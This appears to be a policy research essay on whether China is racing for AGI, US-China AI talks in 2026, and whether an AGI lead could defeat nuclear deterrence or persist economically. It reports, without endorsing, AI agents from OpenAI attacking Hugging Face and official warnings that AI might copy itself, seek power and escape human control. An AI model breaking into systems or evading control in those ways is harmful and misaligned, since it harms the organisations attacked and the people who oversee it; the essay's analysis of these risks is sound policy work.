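Articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, have more authority, but how much depends on who signed them. *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition* (Manoj, 2026) describes an issue that led with a speech by Xi Jinping and also carried a piece by its editorial department and articles by named scholars. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research institute on information technology, wrote in *Qiushi* that AI is a strategic question for the country and credited the point to Xi (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). A team from *Qiushi*'s economics desk and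 another research institute announced that China had entered the "first tier" of AI development (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*). The newsletter Sinocism published an English version of the team's article, translated by Anthropic's model Claude and edited by a person.

These texts make large claims about AI's importance to national power, but they do not claim that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

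### Rivalry and loss of control

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has come closest of any Chinese official to American race language. He wrote on 13 September 2026 that AI was "the main battleground for global technological competition", as quoted in NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. Chen also worried about what AI could do to China, naming American models with advanced hacking abilities and including threats to Communist Party rule among the dangers he listed, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

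At about the same time, Trump claimed that Xi had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". This is at best half right, because although Beijing defends the fast pace of its AI development, its officials do talk about the risk of disaster. Xi told a conference in July that AI must always stay under human control. In the same speech he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, which Mint took as a jab at American chip controls.

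China's internet regulator publishes a yearly AI safety framework. The 2025 edition warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition added a risk category for AI agents. The framework has no legal force, but the regulator uses it as a reference when companies register their products, according to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026), a South Korean commentary.

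After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Zhong (2026) asked who would take the blame if AI escaped control, in a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*. Zhong reported a growing view that this was a real risk rather than science fiction. He or she wanted faster work on governance but firmly rejected any refusal to develop AI, and blamed the American preference for letting the market lead. A web commentary carries less weight than an article in the journal itself.

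On 16 November *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some people may read the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the term *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

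The article is some evidence that someone near the top in Beijing has thought about Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show what they want to do about it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might want to get there first or to keep anyone from getting there, and *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down.

Chinese academics can discuss superintelligence in public, at least as a danger. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that AGI would be a tool for processing information, while superintelligence would be more like a living thing and harder to control. State media published the interview in English with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" and a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)). In July, a centre at Fudan University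 released a report on the risks of the "Age of ASI" at China's main AI conference (CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026)).

### What the laboratories say

Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI than their government is. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese business publication in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. His colleague Chen Deli told a conference in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that the success of the AI revolution could even be measured by whether it replaced most jobs. That measure is close to OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. Chen expected the change to disrupt society profoundly, and he wanted AI companies to warn people which jobs would go first.

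Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, is raising $5 billion for its next model, computing infrastructure and a "fully self-training" system. According to OhmyNews, its founder Tang Jie thinks that discussions of safety before anyone has built true AGI may only address low-level problems. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, "a very plain idea". A LessWrong post gives its author's impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they have started to believe in human-level AI but not in something far beyond it. If that is right, they want the technology but do not yet share the belief in superintelligence that makes it seem to offer a decisive advantage.

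Chinese researchers are interested in self-improving AI but are still a long way from having it. In a September preprint, Chinese researchers proposed five levels of self-improvement, where a system at the top level would be "the last AI built by humans". UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* describes an experiment from earlier in the year in which a system called A-Evolve-Training adjusted a language model's training over four rounds and slightly improved the model's test scores. Peter Bentley of University College London pointed out that programs have improved through feedback for decades, and that doing research without human help is far harder. A column in the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) proposes that governments ban unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI and allow experiments only under the strictest security and joint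 international evaluation.

The companies also admit that they are behind. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He said that American companies put a lot of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. Yao Shunyu of Tencent blamed a shortage of chips, and especially of the lithography machines that print them. He also said, in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), that Chinese researchers can reproduce a method within months once somebody has proved that it works, but few will bet on an unproven one. This makes the industry good at following closely but less likely to reach AGI first.

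### Does China want AGI first?

On one reading, Beijing puts adoption, cost and industry ahead of advancing the frontier. This fits Kahl and Mitre's account of several races, in which China is strong in robots and cheap exports. It also fits Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), which attributes the choice to pursue other kinds of progress to both constraints on the industry and government policy. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS, quoted in its *Sharper* (2026), says that Beijing has been pushing a "diffusion agenda".

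Some Chinese scholars support this reading. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, conclude that China's policy has more to do with an ideal of its own development than with global dominance. Both work at Wuhan University, and Beijing would like foreigners to reach the same conclusion. Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that huge spending on AI has done little for productivity outside the technology industry, particularly in America (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). But believing that the stakes are high doesn't have to mean racing for AGI. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University thinks AI will be at least as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution. The English title of his essay (Di, 2025, in *China's AI Strategy*) compares China's approach to Mao's plan of winning the countryside before taking the cities.

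CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, gives the most careful version of the view that parts of the Chinese system do pursue AGI. Stokes looks at the evidence through four different lenses and decides that the truth is a messy mix of all of them. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. This seems right to me as a description of a country where DeepSeek and the State Council plainly want somewhat different things, but it also means that "China" may not have a single aim to discover. -

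Published policy may also conceal what a government intends. A state with a secret AGI programme would have good reason to keep writing about factories. Editors in state media work under political direction, so their silence about a race could mean that they were indifferent or that they had been told not to mention it. But if both open ambition and its absence count as evidence of a race, no evidence could refute the claim that there is one. Observers can also read too much into the evidence they have. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a researcher on Chinese AI at GovAI complains that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole country.

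### What would settle it

A government's actions are harder to fake than its documents. If Beijing wanted above all to reach AGI first, it would probably gather its scarce advanced chips in one or two laboratories and use them for research and training. If it cared more about adoption, many companies would have the chips and would use them mostly to run models for customers. What the companies say fits adoption better. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems, and Lin's team was using most of its computing power to serve customers. This is weak evidence, because American companies also compete with each other and several of them certainly want AGI.

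Secrecy would be another sign that the Chinese government expects AI to bring a decisive advantage. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which lets anyone run and modify them. If the government expected those models to lead to a decisive advantage, it would be giving that advantage away by allowing this. An end to publication would be a reason to worry, but a company might also stop because it wanted to charge for its models or because they had become dangerous.

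If a state were directing a laboratory, officials might choose its projects, replace its private investors with public money, or stop its researchers from travelling and publishing. Zhipu, however, is a listed company that raises its own money. In one commentator's interpretation, published by OhmyNews, Chinese companies speed up AI development and the state slows it down. Even if correct, that would not rule out a secret programme elsewhere.

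The chip shortage makes China's intentions harder to judge. China may favour cheap, widely used models only because it can't get enough chips for anything else. If the shortage eased, a government that really preferred adoption would use the extra chips to spread AI, while one that had been held back by the shortage would use them for much larger training runs.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

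Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to Stokes.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The American text announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. A satirical newsletter, *HELLO, AMERICA* (The Random Archivist, 2026), reproduces the text, and Axios reported the same terms. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)), and Reuters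 reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's American name doesn't show that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence.

The accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more:

- Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions.
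- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase in its title as the outcome, and reports that the two men discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.
- In the Chinese account, Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).
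- The Chinese readout also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which noted that Washington had not yet published a text of its own.

Trump described a decision to create rules, while the Chinese version is closer to a decision to keep talking. Nobody has said what the guardrails would forbid or how either side would check that the other was complying. Bessent's point has a precedent in the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

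None of this has stopped the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The agreements would be useful if an AI system escaped control and each government suspected the other of an attack, but they don't limit how fast either country builds more capable AI.

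### States that cannot expect to be first

Vladimir Putin made one of the earliest and most famous statements of the stakes in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. People usually quote the "ruler of the world" remark as a declaration that Russia was joining the race. But Russia was never likely to win, and his remarks about monopoly and sharing are what one might expect from a leader who thought another country probably would.

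European and Canadian leaders talk mostly about dependence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that leadership in AI was still up for grabs, but she put much of her emphasis on adoption and European computing centres. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the giant companies that own most data centres.

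There are already examples of what he meant. In September Trump publicly urged Google to rethink a $15 billion AI investment in Finland, and the November chip rules restrict whom data centres in other countries may serve. Chinese open-weight models offer a way to depend less on American companies, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS says they are becoming more popular around the world as free alternatives that users can customise. A country that runs one on its own computers can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it still relies on somebody else to develop the next one. OhmyNews is suspicious of American calls to slow down for a similar reason, arguing that strict safety standards would raise the cost of catching up and protect the companies already ahead.

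"Try to be first" is not useful advice for middle powers, even if every premise behind it is true. If the winner's advantage would be decisive, a middle power would be at the winner's mercy, and an alliance would help only as long as the winner chose to honour it. A middle power therefore has more reason to want limits on the race than a quick win for its ally. If the advantage would be large but temporary, it can do well by adopting AI that others invent and keeping more than one supplier. If the developers lose control, it suffers along with everyone else, even though it took no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing.

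A few of these countries do have leverage. Yao called lithography machines China's main bottleneck, and the most advanced ones come from the Netherlands. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's best AI chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is likely to build AGI first, but both can affect how quickly others do.

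## The argument that the first developer could win militarily

Politicians who say that whoever wins at AI will dominate the world seldom explain how, but a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes step by step how a lead in AI could leave a rival unable to fight back. Several critics of the argument start from his version.

### From automated researchers to new weapons

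Aschenbrenner expects the owner of a superintelligence to run billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians day and night, all smarter than the best human ones. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that speed, in his example, an army that entered the twentieth century with horses, rifles and trenches would have modern tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years later.

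The automated researchers would also solve robotics. The leader's factories would multiply, its economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and it could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leader would then have better weapons than its rivals and far more of them.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological lead the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. This is roughly right if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, since a lead of two or three years would then equal 20 or 30 years of normal progress. But a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times as fast as normal.

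His claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive therefore rests on a separate argument. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable systems. The first superintelligences might then win before anyone had built the robot factories, by shutting down a rival's forces through hacking, threatening its leaders with small swarms of drones, or designing new biological weapons.

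A military victory that takes years would require factories, which rivals could see being built. A victory within months would avoid that problem, but it would have to come from hacking and a modest number of new weapons, and it is less clear how these would defeat a country with nuclear missiles.

Aschenbrenner proposes a deal with China and other adversaries rather than a war of conquest. The United States would offer it once it was clear that America would win. The adversaries would accept limits on dangerous technology, and in return the United States would leave them alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He expects them to agree because they would know they had lost.

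### Wonder weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a related argument. They treat superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and they divide the possible results into two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the winner's mercy. It would require something like the ability to find every missile submarine, or a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

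Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive military advantage, since a nuclear-armed state under subnuclear dominance could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply from RAND's programme on the geopolitics of AGI, objects that Hendrycks and his co-authors never explain precisely how superweapons would upset the balance of power, beyond claiming generally that AI favours attackers. The objection is fair, because they name the weapons but say little about how a state would get from a superintelligence to a working weapon.

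Jim Mitre, the RAND vice-president who counted five AI races with Colin Kahl, took the subject to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones, at the touch of a button. He then listed five problems:

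1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first developer a decisive weapon.
2. Systemic shifts: widespread use of AGI might change what makes a country strong, for instance by favouring forces that hide over forces that seek, or large numbers over precision.
3. Empowered non-experts: AGI might explain to untrained people how to make dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might act independently in the world, perhaps against its makers' intentions.
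5. Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself lead to war, especially if states misjudge one another's progress.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in cyberspace. It is easy to imagine a million expert programmers achieving this, because finding software flaws is mostly a matter of thinking, and copying a program doesn't require a factory. But a country that couldn't retaliate in cyberspace would still have its missiles. Mitre claimed only that such a weapon could disrupt the military balance in key regions.

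Mitre's second problem counts against racing. He told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. He treated a decisive first move as a possibility worth investigating. In a video that accompanied the testimony, he advised the government to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon and to plan for the possibility that China would get ahead.

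### Why nuclear weapons set the standard

A large lead in hacking, drones and production might well be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons. To defeat China or Russia, the leader would also have to overcome their second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of their own. Katzke and Futerman make this a condition of any decisive military advantage. They point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major American city to do so. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider fear of such a loss central to explaining why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

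The political scientist James Fearon takes this furthest in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a country destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. America has not persuaded it to give them up, despite having a much larger arsenal.

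Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, the robot factories in Aschenbrenner's argument matter much less than they seem to, because even a billion drones would not make it safe to invade a country that could still destroy New York.

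So the leader has to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, named three ways to do this in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in which Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also took part. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough that the rival could not credibly threaten to retaliate.

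A state could also combine them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do at the same time: prevent the rival from launching as soon as it detects an attack, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale, a former AI evaluations researcher, argues that these have always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks a large AI lead could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

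The attacker would also have to consider more than one rival. Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disarm all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An American strike that disarmed China but left Russia's missiles in place would not meet that standard.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

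Submarines are probably the hardest target. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Intelligence alone could let an AI help find them by combining noisy data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and by picking out faint traces that people would miss. It might also be enough to hack the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines.

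AI could not supply measurements that nobody has taken. To collect them, the leader would need sensors across much of the ocean, including waters that rivals patrol and where they could sabotage the equipment. It would then need underwater drones to follow each submarine the sensors found. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Pimpale thinks that AI-assisted research would improve the drones and that large constellations of radar and laser satellites could do much of the searching. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028. Even on this optimistic view, building these systems would take years.

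Partial success in tracking submarines is quite possible. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. A breakthrough in AI might make such tracking possible again for a time. But an attacker needs to find every submarine at once. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

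China and Russia also carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. AI could help more here, since software is well suited to searching a huge number of satellite images for a disguised truck. But an image is out of date once the truck drives off, so the leader would need nearly continuous coverage and weapons that arrive before the truck has moved. Pimpale expects the radar satellites that search for submarines to find the trucks as well.

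### Missile defence and its costs

Missile defence depends less on intelligence than the other routes do. AI could design better interceptors and software for telling warheads from decoys, but somebody would still have to build, launch and test the interceptors in huge numbers. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them in orbit. The United States considered a similar system in the 1980s but dropped it because of the cost. Its Golden Dome programme has revived the idea.

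Missile defence has always been difficult because attacking is cheaper than defending. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can add missiles faster than the defender can afford to stop them. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, defending would become cheaper. But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the defender would still need extra interceptors to account for decoys and misses.

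Pimpale's own evidence makes even a tenfold cut in costs look ambitious. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to see how much of their spending goes on work that AI could take over. Research and development accounted for 28% to 48%, sales and administration for 21% or 22%, and producing what they sold for the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects savings in production too, because some of that is also desk work and because many components are expensive mainly due to the research and testing behind them. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Such savings are plausible, but even with free research and administration, production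 would have to become three to five times cheaper for total costs to fall tenfold.

### Disrupting command systems

An attack on command systems is the closest the first developer could come to winning through intelligence alone. A nuclear force needs computers and communications to detect an attack and pass on an order, and Mitre's million programmers could search all of that software for flaws without waiting for anything to be manufactured. If a lead of months is ever decisive, such an attack is the most likely reason.

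The programmers would still need access to the systems. States already keep much of their nuclear command equipment off outside networks, and Fearon expects them to isolate it more strictly if they fear AI. He suggests they could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. States could also go back to simpler machines. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the first nuclear bombs contained no computers and that missiles can run on technology from the 1950s.

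A successful hack would probably not last, either. Fearon thinks the attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow the rival's government before communications were restored. Pimpale agrees that nobody is likely to hack an early-warning system outright, but suggests that AI like Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, might confuse or delay such a system, or make its operators trust it less. That could give the attacker a few extra minutes. It could also backfire badly, because officers whose screens suddenly failed might conclude that an attack had begun.

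OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that a swarm of AI agents can break into a company. The attack is weak evidence about whether agents could break into systems that can't be reached from the internet.

### What one submarine does to the decision

According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 nuclear warheads, so an attacker who missed only one submarine could not call the result a victory. Suppose that one submarine with 200 warheads survives the attack, and that the leader's missile defences stop 99% of warheads, which would be an extraordinary achievement. On average, two warheads would still get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be about 13% (0.99^200).

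The next table shows the result for different chances of sinking each submarine, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all ten | Chance that at least one warhead lands |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.9% |

In the middle row, the leader has a 99% chance of sinking any given submarine and a 99% chance of stopping any given warhead, but still has about a one-in-twelve chance of losing at least one city. That gamble makes sense only if the leader thinks losing cities would be less than 11 times as bad as victory would be good. It is hard to think of a victory that valuable to a country that is already rich, safe and ahead. The choice is different for a leader who expects to be attacked soon anyway.

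If each submarine carried 20 warheads, the risk in the middle row would fall from 8% to about 2%, so missile defence would help much more against a small arsenal than against a large one. If one flaw in the sensors could hide the whole fleet, the chance of sinking all ten submarines would be higher than the table shows for the same odds per submarine, but a failure would leave many at sea instead of one. The table also leaves out silos, trucks and bombers, all of which add to the risk.

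### What rivals could do about it

The argument so far assumes that the rival does nothing, but real governments would react. A navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also use the new sensors to guard the waters near home where their submarines usually operate. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines to lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A state that feared missile defences could deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

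AI may also be better at hiding things than at finding them. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that some of the detection problems in a disarming strike are too complex for any computer to solve, and that decoys can make them even harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Geist thinks AI could be a "fog of war machine" that spreads confusion and so helps deterrence survive. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but say such a machine could undermine deterrence, because it could hide an attacker's intentions.

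Pimpale answers that countermeasures cost money. If AI makes the leader's weapons much cheaper, a rival may spend more on another silo than the leader spends on the missile that destroys it. The argument holds for silos and submarines, but not obviously for decoys, which can be very cheap.

A better answer is that countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy's account of move and countermove assumes that the other side has time to respond, and Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff could change the outlook for deterrence. However, some protections would already be in place, such as submarines on patrol and equipment that is off the network. The leader also needs time to build its satellites and interceptors, which will be visible during construction, so its success depends on finishing before its rivals adapt.

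The length of the first developer's lead matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would bring a decisive advantage. In their example, a state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also think slow progress in robotics would hold back the mass production of weapons, at least in the short term. A rival could also steal the leading model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means that a company can keep out the most capable states.

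Fearon adds that even with a brilliant design for a weapon, people still have to build the factories, agree on thousands of small decisions, and retrain the armed forces, and many of them will have conflicting interests. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on AI. Aschenbrenner would reply that fully automated labour removes many of these people from the process, though he admits that nobody knows how much friction would remain.

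### Weapons that nobody can imagine yet

Supporters can always say that superintelligence would invent something today's strategists cannot foresee. Aschenbrenner, for example, mentions a way to switch off all nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon calls this kind of debate "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics permits, he says, no policy offers protection. Racing for such powers would not make much sense either, since no country could safely trust its own leaders with them.

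He proposes some limits on AI. It will not travel faster than light, it cannot foresee the direction of an attack if a general picks it by tossing a coin in private, and it cannot reliably forecast events that depend on a vast number of small, hidden causes, such as whether a particular war will turn nuclear.

These limits rule out omniscience but still allow for many weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. So even if nobody can describe a decisive weapon, one may still be possible. But this example doesn't help a government estimate how likely such a weapon is or how long a lead it would take to build one.

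### Confidence and the will to attack

A leader would need confidence that a disarming strike would work, as well as the weapons to carry it out. A state can test a satellite or an interceptor, but it cannot rehearse a disarming strike on a nuclear power. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for a plan with thousands of uncertain steps and no trial run. The 99% figures in the table are therefore more generous than they look, because no real leader would know them. The rival's retaliation is also untested, but it can fail in many places and still destroy a city.

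Lalwani asks what would happen if somebody told the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to decide whether to risk the country on that claim. AI's record of being right about many other things by then might lead him to trust it, but that record is less reassuring when a rival has been working hard to deceive the system.

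Moral limits also restrain a disarming strike, because Cold War planners expected even a perfect one to kill tens of millions of people through fallout. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint. Drawing on a 2017 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, he argues that very precise missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and little or no fallout, so a strike might kill tens of thousands instead. Governments have started wars that killed as many. But the lower estimate assumes that the strike works and that nobody retaliates.

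An attacker also could not know in advance whether its rival would retaliate. After losing nearly everything, the rival's leaders might decide not to fire the missiles on their last submarine, since doing so would invite the destruction of their cities, but the attacker would be gambling on that.

Fearon therefore considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike and better odds of disarming the enemy make both more nervous.

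### Winning without a war

The leader may not need to fight. Pimpale argues that a state that could credibly threaten to win almost any war would have enormous bargaining power, even if it never used its nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China also relies on this bargaining power. In both cases, though, the strength of the threat depends on the belief that the leader could disarm its rival.

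Fearon thinks the leader's bargaining power would be limited if the rival still had a second strike. A nuclear state can respond to a demand it finds intolerable by raising the risk of nuclear war. This offers less protection when one side has less at stake than the other.

Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize disputed territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Such gains could change who holds territory without giving any country control over a nuclear-armed rival. Even in these conflicts, he guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

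Persuasion would avoid the problem of submarines because it would work on the people who command them. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that AGI's advocates have claimed it could provide tools to "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems". Fearon agrees that little could stop an AI that got large majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, but he finds the idea fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone. A divided rival might be weaker, but it would still have working missiles and would not necessarily be obedient.

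A leader could also gain if its rivals wrongly believed it had an advantage. But frightened rivals may not give in. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. Mueller stresses that such beliefs matter more for stability than the actual state of the technology. Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the collection, warns that a state that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might feel compelled to strike first.

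RAND has since proposed a policy that does not depend on settling the argument. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however AGI develops.

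## Economic models of whether an early lead lasts

A country that leads in AI might pull so far ahead economically that it would never need to threaten anyone. This depends on whether its lead grows or shrinks after the first few years. Technological leads have usually shrunk, but some recent work describes conditions under which an AI lead would keep growing.

### Why a lead might shrink or grow

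Followers can copy the discoveries that the leader has to make. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the common assumption that an early advantage in AI will last. It argues that AI spreads unusually fast, partly because it gets cheap so quickly. The cost of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (chunks of text) between November 2022 and October 2024.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models copying with an equation. Each month the follower gains the progress from its own research plus a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the leader. Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit a month, the follower's own research adds 0.8, and copying closes 5% of the gap. The gap stops growing at 4 units, because copying then supplies the missing 0.2. The follower never catches up but stays within four months of the leader. In the paper's equation, though, better AI also speeds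 up each country's research, so the leader's monthly advantage can grow and the gap may not level off.

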